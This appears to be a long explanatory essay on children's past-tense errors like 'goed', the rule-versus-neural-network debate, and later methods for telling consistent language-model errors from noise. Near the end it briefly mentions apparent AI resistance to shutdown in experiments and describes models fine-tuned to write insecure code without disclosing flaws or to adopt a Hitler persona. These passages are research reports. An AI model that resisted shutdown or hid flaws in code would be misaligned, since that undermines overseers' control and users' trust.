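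Adam's record shows the same effect. *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English* (Maslen, Theakston and colleagues, 2004) reports that Maratsos found error rates for Adam of 3.6% overall and 54% on the 22 verbs that appeared between one and nine times. The overall rate is twice the 1.8% that Marcus and colleagues found. Maratsos left out verbs such as "put", whose past looks the same as the present, along with "be", "do", "have" and "get".

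Marcus and colleagues had reasons to distrust the error rates for rare verbs. A verb that appears once can only have an error rate of 0% or 100%. Maratsos replied that an average over many such verbs is much more reliable than the rate for any one of them. A more serious problem is that a child may not yet know the irregular form of a rare verb, in which case errors are consistent with blocking. Maratsos therefore looked at what children said after they had first used the correct form, and found that their error rates were still substantial. For Adam and Sarah, this evidence comes from only a few recorded uses of each verb.

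Abe's record is much fuller. If knowing an irregular form blocks the rule, his errors on a verb should have dropped sharply once he had learned its irregular form. Maratsos examined the 15 verbs with the most data, and only "fall" clearly followed this pattern. Abe improved slowly on eight others, including "eat" and "go". He used "ate" in his first month of recordings but kept making errors on the verb for months. He showed no clear improvement on "come", "hear" and "win", and made hardly any errors on the last three verbs.

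Marcus and colleagues had described most of Abe's monthly curves as chaotic, but Maratsos thought much of the variation had a cause. Joseph Stemberger had found that Abe tended to choose the form whose vowel was more common in his speech. This helps explain why he often said "comed" but rarely "finded".

Trouble retrieving words probably doesn't explain Abe's errors. He scored highly on a vocabulary test, spoke fluently, and marked the past tense more reliably than Adam or Sarah. He had also begun using regular past tenses relatively early, which would make -ed a stronger competitor. Maratsos reports that Steven Pinker, who helped propose the blocking account, had publicly accepted that it could not explain Abe's data.

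### A fuller record of one child

One way to test Maratsos's argument is to record more of what a child says. Maslen and colleagues used 330 hours of recordings of a boy they call Brian, made between his second and fourth birthdays. These captured an estimated 8–10% of his speech during the periods they covered, compared with 1–2% of a child's speech in the earlier recordings.

Brian's overall error rate was 7.8%, but it reached 43.5% in one group of recordings, shortly before he turned three. His rate was 23% on verbs he used fewer than ten times and below 2% on those he used at least 100 times. This supports Maratsos's point about pooling, though the rate for rare verbs was less than half of Adam's.

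In the recordings, Brian's mother said "went" 1,040 times before he first said "goed", and he had already said "went" himself. He then said "goed" on and off for about two months. He said "came" 18 times before his first error with "come", then made errors for almost a year. Since the recordings contain at most a tenth of the conversation, he had probably heard each correct form thousands of times. He also said "droved" ten times, even though "drove" should have blocked the rule.

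These results are difficult to explain if children need only a few encounters with an irregular form to learn it. A supporter of blocking could reply that reliable retrieval takes hundreds or thousands of encounters. Maratsos had considered this reply and observed that error rates could then no longer distinguish the two accounts, because both would predict a long period in which the child says both "came" and "comed", with "comed" slowly disappearing.

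### From error rates to rules

The low error rates refuted the textbook account that learning the regular pattern erases the exceptions, since children who begin to say "comed" do not generally stop saying "came". The rates were less useful for deciding whether "comed" is a slip or a form that the child's grammar allows. The best evidence on that question is what happens to each verb after the child has learned its irregular past. In the fullest records, this evidence favours competition between the regular and irregular forms over quick blocking of the regular form.

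Marcus and colleagues had argued that only a system of rules and symbols could implement blocking, so evidence for blocking would have been evidence for rules. Evidence against blocking, however, does not show that children have no rule for -ed. Maratsos stressed that competition is compatible with both symbolic rules and networks. A rule can produce a "comed" that competes with a stored "came", just as two patterns in a network can compete. He concluded that overregularization was theoretically neutral between rules and networks.

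The distribution of errors across verbs bears more directly on whether children use a rule. If children extend -ed by resemblance, they should make more errors on "feel" because it sounds like the regular verbs "heal" and "peel". Marcus found no such effect, but did find that children made fewer errors on irregular verbs that sound like other irregular verbs, such as "sing" and "ring". He inferred that children store irregular forms in a memory sensitive to resemblance and add -ed by a rule that applies regardless of resemblance. However, the average correlation between errors and resemblance to other irregular verbs was only −0.08. With effects that small, and so few errors from most children, failing to find an influence of similar regular verbs is weak evidence that there is none.

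McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, identify other predictions that separate the rule and network accounts. If Pinker and colleagues are right about the rule, children should acquire the regular past tense suddenly and apply it uniformly, whatever a verb sounds like or means. Brain damage should also be able to disrupt the rule separately from the memory for irregular forms. A network account predicts the opposite in each case. Evidence against the rule therefore doesn't have to come from errors like "goed". It would also count against the rule if a child learned to say "walked" gradually, or found some invented verbs easier to put in the past tense than others.

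## Can a network with no explicit rules make the same mistakes?

*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), by the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, described a neural network that learned to turn verbs into their past tenses. Partway through training, it began to favour forms like "gived" for verbs it had already largely learned. Nobody had given it a rule for adding -ed, and no part of it represented one. If a network could make this mistake without a rule, children's use of "goed" might not show that they have one.

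Although Rumelhart and McClelland accepted that rules describe how people speak, they objected to the idea that the mind stores those rules as statements, which it can use but the speaker can't put into words. They borrowed a comparison with the honeycomb from the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular shape, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing against one another, and the wax contains no statement of the rule.

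### How the network worked

The network had 460 input units representing the sounds of the plain verb and 460 output units representing the sounds of its past tense. Each unit was either on or off. Every input unit was connected to every output unit, giving 211,600 adjustable weights.

A set of on-off units has no order, so to represent the order of sounds in a word, Rumelhart and McClelland broke each word into overlapping triples, an idea they took from the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren. "Came" has three sounds, so its triples are start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. With 35 different sounds there are 42,875 possible triples, and a unit for each would have required about two billion connections, so they made each unit represent a combination of sound properties instead. One unit, for example, came on for any vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth. The triple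 k-a-m turned on 16 units, many of which also came on for other words. The researchers made the coding even less specific by also turning on most of the units for similar triples, which helped the network apply what it learned from one verb to verbs that sounded like it.

To produce a past tense, each output unit added up the weights on its connections from the active input units. The unit then came on with probability

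P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T)),

where net is that sum, θ is the unit's own threshold, and T is a constant that sets how random the outcome is. The further the sum was above the threshold, the more likely the unit was to come on.

All the weights started at zero. In training, a program compared each output unit with the correct past tense and changed nothing if the unit was right. If the unit was off when it should have been on, the program added 1 to every weight from an active input unit and lowered the unit's threshold by 1. If the unit was on when it should have been off, the program did the opposite. Seidenberg and Plaut (2014) note that this design was surprising at the time. A rule could produce "baked" but not "took", and rote memory could produce both but could not handle a new verb. The network used one procedure for all of them.

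### How learning regular verbs spoiled the irregular ones

Rumelhart and McClelland first showed how overregularization arises in a network small enough to follow by hand, with eight input units and eight output units. Each input turned on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and one from 7 to 8. The regular pattern kept the first two and swapped 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. The researchers made one of the 18 possible inputs, 1-4-7, an exception that had to stay unchanged.

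They first trained the network on only two examples, the exception and one regular pattern. After 20 presentations of each, the output units were right nearly 90% of the time. With so few examples, it made no difference that one was an exception.

Then they trained the network on all 18 patterns. Input unit 7 is on in nine of these, and in eight of the nine the correct output is 8. The weight from 7 to 8 therefore grew quickly, and after ten passes through the examples the network was turning 1-4-7, which it used to get right, into 1-4-8. It still got 1-4-7 wrong more than half the time after 40 passes. But weights change only when the network makes a mistake, so once it was getting the regular patterns almost perfectly right, they had little further effect, and the exception could gradually reshape the weights. After 500 passes the network handled all 18 patterns correctly nearly every time.

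Performance on the verbs followed the same course. The researchers first trained the large network on ten very frequent verbs, eight of them irregular, such as "come" and "go", showing it each verb ten times. They then added 410 less frequent verbs, 334 of them regular, and went through the whole set another 190 times. The share of regular verbs jumped from 20% to 80% at once, and performance on the eight original irregular verbs immediately fell. For about the next 20 passes, the regularized forms together were stronger than the correct ones. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

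"Stronger" here means that a candidate better accounted for the output units that were on. For each irregular verb, the researchers compared only a few candidates, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved", because letting the network choose from all possible strings of sounds throughout training would have taken more than three years of computer time. The curve therefore shows that "gived" temporarily scored higher than "gave", but not that it would have scored higher than every other string. The curve also comes from a single training run.

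Other similarities to children were more impressive because the researchers had not set out to produce them. Young children often leave verbs that end in *t* or *d* unchanged in the past tense, perhaps because these verbs already sound like past tenses, and the network had the same tendency. As training went on, forms like "ated" became more common relative to forms like "eated", a shift Stan Kuczaj had also found in children. The network also tended to regularize verbs like "know" and "see" most strongly and verbs like "feel" and "catch" less, as preschool children do.

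### Pinker and Prince on the sudden switch

Two years later, Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a long critique, *On Language and Connectionism* (1988). They pointed out that the drop in performance began exactly when the 410 new verbs arrived, and argued that the researchers had in effect built the U-shaped curve into the training schedule. With other changes to the mix of verbs, the same network could probably have produced almost any curve, including one in which it regularized first and learned the exceptions later.

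Rumelhart and McClelland had anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that parents do not suddenly start using regular verbs, but suggested that children can learn a verb's past tense only once they know its present tense well. Since children's vocabularies grow very rapidly at some point, the set of verbs whose past tense they can learn might change quite abruptly.

Pinker and Prince checked this against records of the speech of Adam, Eve and Sarah, whose errors Marcus and colleagues later counted. At every stage, about half of the different verbs each child used were regular. That proportion did not consistently rise before the child began to overregularize, and a burst of new vocabulary did not always come first. The network's training was also unrealistic in how often it presented irregular verbs. Eve heard irregular verbs about three times as often as regular ones. The network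 saw "go" and "went" only ten times before the regular verbs were introduced, and Pinker and Prince wondered whether it would ever have overregularized if it had seen them 190 times.

They also considered plurals. Only four of the 25 most frequent nouns for countable, concrete things are irregular, so most of the plurals children know are never exceptions. Yet Adam said "feet" nine times in his recordings before he first said "foots", and Sarah said it 18 times. This is a good argument that the errors don't require a switch in the input. It is weaker evidence of a U-shaped curve, because a child who said "foots" 5% of the time from the start would have a 63% chance of getting nine in a row right, and a 40% chance of getting 18.

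The evidence about verbs seems to rule out the 1986 training schedule as a description of what children experience, but it doesn't show whether a network could overregularize without such a schedule.

The network went through a stage in which the regularized forms generally outranked the correct ones, but later counts of children's speech found no such stage in most children, which further weakens the match.

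### "Membled" and "toureder"

Rumelhart and McClelland also tested the trained network on 86 verbs that it had never seen, 72 of them regular. This time they let it build its own answers and counted any answer whose strength was above 0.2. It did well on some irregular verbs, producing "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", though it also produced "weeped" and "clinged". Its errors on regular verbs were much stranger:

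| Verb | Incorrect form | Was the correct form also above 0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| mail | membled | yes |
| tour | toureder | yes |
| squat | squawked | yes |
| sip | sepped | yes |
| slip | slept | no |
| type | typeded | no |
| hug | hug | no |

Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures among the 72 regular verbs. For six of these, including "jump" and "soak", no answer exceeded the strength threshold of 0.2. For the other 18, at least one wrong answer did, but in 12 of those cases the correct form did too. Rumelhart and McClelland counted those 12 as successes, so by their count the network was right on 60 of the 66 verbs for which it gave any answer. The success rate is therefore 67% or 83% of the 72 verbs, depending on whether a correct answer counts when a wrong one also exceeds the threshold.

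Even on the more generous count, "membled" is a problem. Rumelhart and McClelland conceded that people were unlikely to make such errors and suggested that extra connections among the output units might filter them out. They also argued that children are not perfect. They cited Berko's experiment with made-up verbs, in which kindergarten and first-grade children gave the regular past tense only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that such experiments notoriously underestimate what children can do, and that children in any case grow into adults who never say "membled".

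Pinker and Prince argued that the network could not represent "any verb". A rule that adds -ed to a stem works whatever the stem sounds like, but the network's output depended entirely on particular features of sound. If a new verb shared too few features with the training verbs, or shared features that led to conflicting outputs, the network could fail to produce a clear answer. Because it received only the sounds of verbs, it also had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense.

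The network's strange error "membled" is more informative than the common error "comed". A child might say "comed" with or without a rule, but "membled" would be extremely surprising from any English speaker, so it is strong evidence that the network and people form past tenses differently. The error does not show which part of the network is at fault. The cause could be the lack of a rule, the coding of sounds, or the method for turning active units back into a word, and a later model could change either of the last two without adding a rule.

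### Does the dip need a change in the data?

The psychologists Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman removed the switch by keeping the set of verbs the same throughout training. *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition* (Plunkett, 1991) reports simulations with an artificial language of 500 verbs. To form the past tense, some verbs added a suffix, some changed a vowel, some stayed the same (like "hit"), and a few took a form unrelated to the stem (like "went"). The network had a middle layer of 20 units between input and output. It was trained with backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it accordingly.

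In many of these simulations, the network still added the suffix to verbs of the "went" type for a period, then recovered. Plunkett attributed this to competition for a single set of weights. The network had to reorganize them to suit the most common pattern before it could accommodate the exceptions again. In one series, the researchers had assigned verbs to the four types at random, so the overgeneralization was not caused by irregular verbs that happened to sound regular.

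The results depended heavily on how many verbs of each type the network saw and how often it saw each one. It could master verbs of the "went" type only if they were few and each appeared often, as is the case in English. When a large group of irregular verbs appeared very frequently, performance on the regular verbs collapsed. None of the networks in the random series mastered all four types at once. Performance improved when the researchers gave the irregular types characteristic sounds, for example by making all the unchanging verbs end in a sound like *t* or *d*. Plunkett acknowledged that the input was still far from what a child hears, not least because the verbs had no meanings.

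*From rote learning to system building* (Plunkett and Marchman, 1993) describes later simulations in which the vocabulary grew gradually. The network moved from learning verbs by rote to treating them systematically, and the timing depended on how many regular and irregular verbs it had been trained on. This is a better answer to Pinker and Prince than it may appear, because children's vocabularies do grow gradually, even if the proportion of regular verbs in them stays about the same.

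By 2018, recurrent networks, which process a word one sound at a time, could do much better than the networks of the 1980s. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) trained one on English verbs, keeping the data fixed throughout. Its overall accuracy didn't clearly dip, but individual verbs alternated between the correct and overregularized forms before the network mastered them, as Plunkett and Marchman had predicted. Abe also used "came" and "comed" side by side, and most children's overall accuracy barely falls, so this network was arguably closer to real children than the 1986 network was.

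### A dip without any verbs

In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, Sabatelli (2026) tested a minimal version of the problem by training networks to reproduce a curve. For each number x between 0 and 1, the correct output was sin(2πx), except between 0.55 and 0.70, where it was 0.8 higher. The sine curve represents the regular pattern, and the raised section represents the irregular verbs. About 15% of the 256 training points were exceptions, and this proportion never changed.

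The advantage of this design is that both the regular and the exceptional answers are known at every point. Sabatelli measured how far the network's output was above the regular curve in the middle of the raised stretch. An offset of 0 would mean the network was treating the exceptions as regular, and an offset of 0.8 would mean it had learned them fully. Averaged over 20 networks with different random starting points, the offset rose to about 0.65 early in training, fell to 0.43, and then climbed towards 0.8. While the offset was falling, the error on the exceptions increased several-fold and the error on the regular points kept shrinking.

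The dip was deeper when exceptions were rarer. When they made up 2.5% of the training points, or about six of the 256, the offset fell by around 0.5. At 40% it hardly fell at all. Sabatelli also tried three other curves with the same raised stretch. Two produced a dip, and in one of these the offset fell from 0.768 to 0.412. The third produced almost no dip, as the offset fell by 0.005. So rare exceptions do not guarantee overregularization, and the shape of the regular pattern also matters. Sabatelli leaves open which feature of the shape matters.

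Another possible explanation for the dip is that the networks started near the right answers by accident, moved away as they learned the curve, and only then learned the exceptions. Networks usually start with outputs near zero. Over the stretch where Sabatelli measured the offset, the sine curve averages about −0.70, so a network that output zero for every input would have an offset of 0.70, close to the correct 0.8, without having learned anything about the exceptions. For the three curves that produced a dip, the correct exceptional answers average between −0.1 and 0.1 in this stretch, but for the curve that did not, they average about 1.3.

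Some of the early learning may have been real, since the error on the exceptions at first fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Sabatelli could check this by shifting all the answers up or down so that those for the exceptions were no longer near zero. If the early drop in error disappeared, the experiment would mainly show that a right answer early in training can be as misleading as one late in training.

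Even if the dip survives that test, it only partly resembles "goed". A child says either "went" or "goed", whereas the average output of these networks stayed somewhere between the regular and exceptional answers. All of Sabatelli's exceptions also follow one pattern, unlike English irregular verbs, so we can't compare the 40% at which the dip vanished with the proportion of irregular verbs that children know. But the experiment supports the general claim that a network trained on an unchanging mixture can get worse at exceptions while getting better at everything else.

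### Errors in the wrong direction

Children rarely make over-irregularizations like "brang". Networks have avoided these errors less consistently. The 1986 network, for example, produced "slept" for "slip". Plunkett also found that networks spread vowel changes to regular verbs, and that their errors were rarely all of one kind. Plunkett noted that children make some errors like these too, though less often than they wrongly add -ed.

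On irregular verbs that it had not seen in training, Kirov and Cotterell's network made only overregularization errors such as "throwed" and produced no blends like "ated". This was a clear improvement on the 1986 network and seemed to solve the problem, but to find out whether a network over-irregularizes, we mainly need to look at regular verbs.

The comparison with people was also less secure than it first appeared. Kirov and Cotterell concluded that their type of network could model the English past tense, according to *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (2022). In *Are we there yet?* (2019), Corkery and colleagues repeated the experiment and compared the results with people's average ratings of each past-tense form. They found that the match with people varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting points. The earlier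 work calls for caution too, because a striking error from one run may reveal more about that run than about networks of its kind.

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) argued that the networks of the day had still not overcome the old objections. They depended too much on how frequent a pattern was, did not get temporarily worse where children do, and did not show children's strong tendency to overregularize rather than over-irregularize. Children overregularize whether or not the regular pattern is the most common one, so a network that extends only the most common pattern could match English-speaking children but fail in a language where children extend a minority pattern.

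Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, still have this problem. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) looks at a pattern in Spanish, where some verbs have a special stem in the "I" form of the present tense and throughout the present subjunctive. For example, "poner" becomes "pongo" and "ponga". Transformers extend this pattern too widely, while people tend to underlearn it.

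These results are stronger evidence against particular networks than their lack of explicit rules is. If children say "comed" far more often than "brang", and a network makes the two kinds of error about equally often, it is a poor model of those children even if it produces "comed" at the right rate. A network with a different design, or one trained on data closer to what children hear, might produce the two errors in the right proportion, so the mismatch doesn't count against all networks.

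### Rules that also change gradually

Rule-based systems can make the same mistakes for much the same reasons. Pinker and Prince showed this by sketching a simple one. It compares each verb with its past tense and forms a rule, such as changing "ee" to "oh" in verbs that sound like "speak". A rule gains strength every time another verb follows it. When several rules fit a verb, the system multiplies each rule's strength by how closely the rule matches the verb, then applies the rule with the highest result.

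In Pinker and Prince's example, a rule's score is how closely it matches the verb multiplied by its strength. For "speak", the rule that produces "spoke" has a match of 0.75 and a strength of 1, so it scores 0.75. The regular rule has a match of 0.2 and a strength of 2, so it scores 0.4, and the system produces "spoke". After more regular verbs have come in, the regular rule has a strength of 4 and scores 0.8, so the system switches to "speaked". Pinker and Prince did not think children learn this way. They used the example to show that the 1986 network overregularized because its patterns gained strength and competed with one another, and that rules can do the same.

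Pinker and Prince made a similar argument about which irregular verbs children find hardest. The network's ranking of six groups of verbs had a correlation of 0.77 with children's error rates during the first five passes after the switch, which then fell to 0.31 and then 0.14. Pinker and Prince got 0.71 by counting how many verbs shared each vowel change. With only six groups, none of these figures is precise, but a match that a simple count can reproduce is weak evidence for a model.

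*Error and Expectation in Language Learning* (2013), by Michael Ramscar, Melody Dye and Stewart McCauley, argues that children learn from the difference between what they expect to hear and what they do hear. A child who has learned plurals like "rats" comes to expect "mouses". As adults keep saying "mice", that expectation weakens, and the error eventually disappears without correction. Their model predicted that practice with regular plurals would make "mouses" more common early in learning but less common later. They found this pattern in an experiment, in which recalling things with regular plurals increased overregularization in four-year-olds and reduced it in six-year-olds. The reduction is the more telling result, because one would ordinarily expect practice with a regular pattern to encourage overregularization.

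The best evidence against Pinker's version of the rule account also goes beyond the errors. McClelland and Patterson review studies that bear on whether children acquire the rule suddenly and apply it uniformly. Marcus and colleagues had reported that Adam's marking of regular verbs rose from 0 to 100% within three months, but the 100% came from just eight observations. The full data suggest that Adam, Eve and Sarah each took about a year to mark the past tense fairly reliably, and a fuller analysis by James Hoeffner pointed to an even more gradual process. English also has more than 300 verbs that end like "rush" or "laugh", all of them regular. People rated the regular past tense of invented verbs higher when the verbs had dependable endings like these, but such differences should not matter if Pinker's rule applies uniformly.

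Meaning also had an effect. Ramscar asked people for the past tense of an invented verb, "frink". When the context suggested drinking, they usually said "frank", but when it suggested blinking, they were more likely to say "frinked". We wouldn't expect a rule that applied to any verb without a stored past tense to depend on what the verb meant.

McClelland and Patterson add that most English irregular verbs are only partly irregular. By their count, 59% of the 181 exceptions have a past tense that ends in *t* or *d*, as regular verbs do. "Kept" is "keep" with a regular ending and a different vowel. A network can use the same weights for this ending as for the one in "helped", while a system that keeps exceptions in a separate memory gains nothing from the similarity.

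McClelland and Patterson grant that a rule-based model could be "empirically indistinguishable" from a network if its rules strengthened gradually, took sound and meaning into account, and produced their results with some probability. They suggest that the rules might then be summaries of what a network's connections do. The evidence they review would still count against Pinker's sudden, uniform rule, and against a network that produces "membled". But a child's "goed" would fit a gradual rule and a better network equally well.

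## How can a systematic mistake be told apart from noise?

A strange answer from a language model may be a slip that the model would not repeat in a hundred more attempts. A researcher therefore has to check that a mistake recurs before asking which rule produced it.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia twenty times, and it answers "Sydney" every time. The error is too consistent to be a random slip, but the model may have memorised one false statement. Now suppose the same model also answers "Istanbul" for Turkey, "Toronto" for Canada and "São Paulo" for Brazil. Each answer is the country's largest city, and this pattern across countries suggests that the model has learned a general rule. A researcher could then predict that it will say "Almaty" for Kazakhstan.

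### Asking the same question again

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called a model's wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 more answers sampled for the same question all meant the same thing as the first. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so a larger model's remaining errors are more likely to repeat.

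Different models rarely shared these errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues suggest that these errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they did not test either idea. If common misconceptions were the main cause, we might expect more overlap, though the Llama model is five times larger and may know more of the answers.

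Fifteen identical answers can also come from a fairly mild preference. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely words more likely. For a one-word answer, this setting squares each probability and rescales them to add up to 1. If a model assigns a probability of 80% to a wrong answer and 20% to the right one, these become 94% and 6%, and all 15 samples will be wrong about 40% of the time. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, this would happen only 3.5% of the time.

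### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured consistency as a matter of degree. They sampled many answers to each question and calculated a central answer, which is a kind of average. Bias is how far the central answer is from the correct one, and variance is how widely the samples scatter around the central answer. The two add up to the total error:

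Error = Bias² + Variance.

In their main version, a model's answer is a probability distribution over the options. If y is the correct answer, f a sampled answer and f̄ the central one, then Bias² is D(y‖f̄) and Variance is the average of D(f̄‖f). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and f̄ is a geometric mean of the samples. For a whole set of questions, they define

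Error-incoherence = Σ Variance / Σ Error.

A value of 0 means that the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means that all its errors are inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues used at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice tests, they asked each question with ten different sets of example questions before it and drew three answers with each set. Statisticians normally use the bias-variance decomposition to compare models from repeated training runs, but Hägele and colleagues kept the model fixed. If the trained model always gave the same wrong answer, the error would therefore count as bias even if it depended on the random starting point of training, as some of the past-tense networks' errors did.

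The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety-related behaviour. On all the tasks, answers or errors varied more when the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions call for longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain why error-incoherence rises with reasoning length. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. A LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, suggests that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one, whatever model produces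 it. This is a good reason not to treat the result as a finding about the models themselves. Under either explanation, a single wrong answer is weaker evidence of a rule after long reasoning than after short reasoning, because the next attempt is more likely to end differently.

The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence on MMLU fell with size for easy questions but stayed level or rose for the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

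Averaging several answers is a simple way to find errors that are not noise. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of o4-mini's answers on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but bias did not change. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that extra sampling can reduce variability without changing a shared systematic error.

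But bias alone doesn't show that a model has learned a rule. Hägele and colleagues calculate bias for each question separately and add up the results, so a model with a hundred unrelated memorised falsehoods could have the same bias as one that makes a hundred errors by following a single faulty rule. They write that failures dominated by bias correspond to consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, but consistent pursuit would also require the errors on different questions to fit the same objective.

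### Measuring the same data differently

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found that error-incoherence can behave oddly. They made up several sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with Hägele and colleagues' code.

| Invented model | Error-incoherence | Correct answers | Answers with first wrong option | Answers with second wrong option |
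|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always right | 1.000 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly favours the right answer | 0.997 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Has no preference | 0.940 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nearly always wrong in the same way | 0.125 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

A model that is right eight times in nine gets the maximum score, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times in nine scores only 0.125. The reason is that the geometric mean puts nearly all its weight on the most common answer. Let g be the share of samples with the correct answer and m the share with the most common answer. Then, up to a constant,

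Error ≈ 1 − g, Bias² ≈ m − g, Variance ≈ 1 − m.

If the most common answer is correct, m equals g, so the bias is zero and all the error counts as variance. For the model that is usually wrong, m is 8/9 and g is 1/9, so the ratio is (1/9)/(8/9), or 0.125.

The score of 1.000 makes sense as a description of the model's errors, since its one wrong answer in nine was not typical of it, but is misleading about the model as a whole, which hardly ever changes its answer. Hägele and colleagues defined the measure as a share of error and noted that it can rise while total error falls, but the word "incoherence" suggests a property of the whole model. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, similarly criticized the gap between the word's technical and ordinary meanings. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of Hägele's co-authors, replied to criticism by defending simple definitions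 that researchers can measure, which he expected to predict the failures of very capable systems better than thought experiments would.

The distinction matters most when comparing models of different sizes. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 40 questions and is right 80% of the time on ten others. Using the approximations above, its variance is 10 × 0.2 = 2 and its total error is 42, so its error-incoherence is about 5%. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to two questions and is right 80% of the time on five others. Its variance is 1 and its total error is 3, so its error-incoherence is 33%. The larger model changes its answers half as often, but its error-incoherence is seven times as high because it makes far fewer consistent errors.

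Graham and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice with three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions. Error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They then calculated four other measures from the same answers:

- the entropy of the answers, which is higher when they are spread more evenly over the options
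- how often two answers to the same question disagree
- how often an answer differs from the model's most common one
- how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right.

All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. So larger models are more consistent overall, even if inconsistency makes up a larger share of their remaining errors.

This criticism does less to weaken the finding that error-incoherence rises with reasoning length. Error-incoherence tends to rise with accuracy, but the models were less accurate on the questions that led to the longest reasoning. The flaw should therefore have lowered error-incoherence on those questions.

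### Contradictions that are hard to excuse

Answers can also vary for reasons other than error. If a question is ambiguous, a model may interpret it differently from one sample to the next. Such ambiguity may explain some of the apparent resistance to being shut down in experiments. Answers may also vary because the model has no preference among the options. Graham and colleagues mention an experiment that forced models to choose between saving people of different nationalities. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

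To reduce both problems, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obvious best answer. One was whether it is all right to keep the cash from a lost wallet and post the wallet back. The models could answer in free text, so a model could reply every time that a question was unclear, or that it had no preference, and still count as consistent.

They asked each question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the answers into groups, separating answers that no single speaker could sincerely stand behind. If p is the share of answers in each group, the spread is

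H = −Σ p ln p.

The entropy H is zero if all 20 answers are compatible. An even split between two incompatible positions gives 0.69, and a single answer that is incompatible with the other 19 gives 0.20. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of positions.

The 16 general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average spread of 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. Each kept to one position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained further on one narrow kind of data had very different results. The version trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws had a spread of 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. When Graham and colleagues asked it who it was, its 20 answers described five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1's answers were all compatible.

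A model trained on facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography often identified itself as Hitler when asked "Who are you?", and earlier researchers had described it as adopting a Hitler persona. But it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" The second question is a conflict item because two explanations of the first answer predict different responses to it. A model with a stable Hitler persona would have no reason to think the user was Hitler, but a model that brings up Hitler in response to many kinds of question might well say so.

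Graham and colleagues also separated random variation from variation with a cause. They asked 20 factual questions neutrally and with two irrelevant additions, such as a tip or a threat. They then divided the total spread of the answers into the average spread within each version of a question and the extra spread that appeared when they pooled the versions. A threat that reliably changed a model's answer would increase the extra spread. But where the answers varied much, most of the spread was within single versions, so the models gave different answers even when the wording stayed the same.

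These results depend on the choice of questions. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of a clear-cut answer resembles what companies train their models to say, which could favour the general-purpose models. Three of the narrowly trained models, including the insecure-code one, had also become worse at school mathematics, so lost ability may explain some of their contradictions. Other narrowly trained models lost no ability but still contradicted themselves more than the general-purpose models did.

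A low spread does not show that a model is right or that it follows a rule. A model that always output "Sydney" would have a spread of zero. A high spread is more informative here because it counts against any single rule that would give the same answer every time.

### Do errors fall on the same questions?

A researcher can also check whether the questions a system gets wrong follow a pattern. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested fast models that choose an AI agent's next action from a list without writing out their reasoning. Each test situation included a goal, a history of actions and results, and the available actions. The researchers also asked the models factual questions about the situation, such as what the agent was carrying. They were particularly interested in cases where a model answered all of these questions correctly but still chose the wrong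 action.

The 14 most capable fast systems produced 53,382 of these errors across 19,663 situations, so an average system made one in about 19% of situations. If the errors were noise, different systems would make them in the same situations only by coincidence. To estimate how often that would happen, Li and colleagues randomly reassigned each system's errors to other situations within the same part of the benchmark. The reassignment kept each system's number of errors in each part the same but removed any link between the errors and particular situations.

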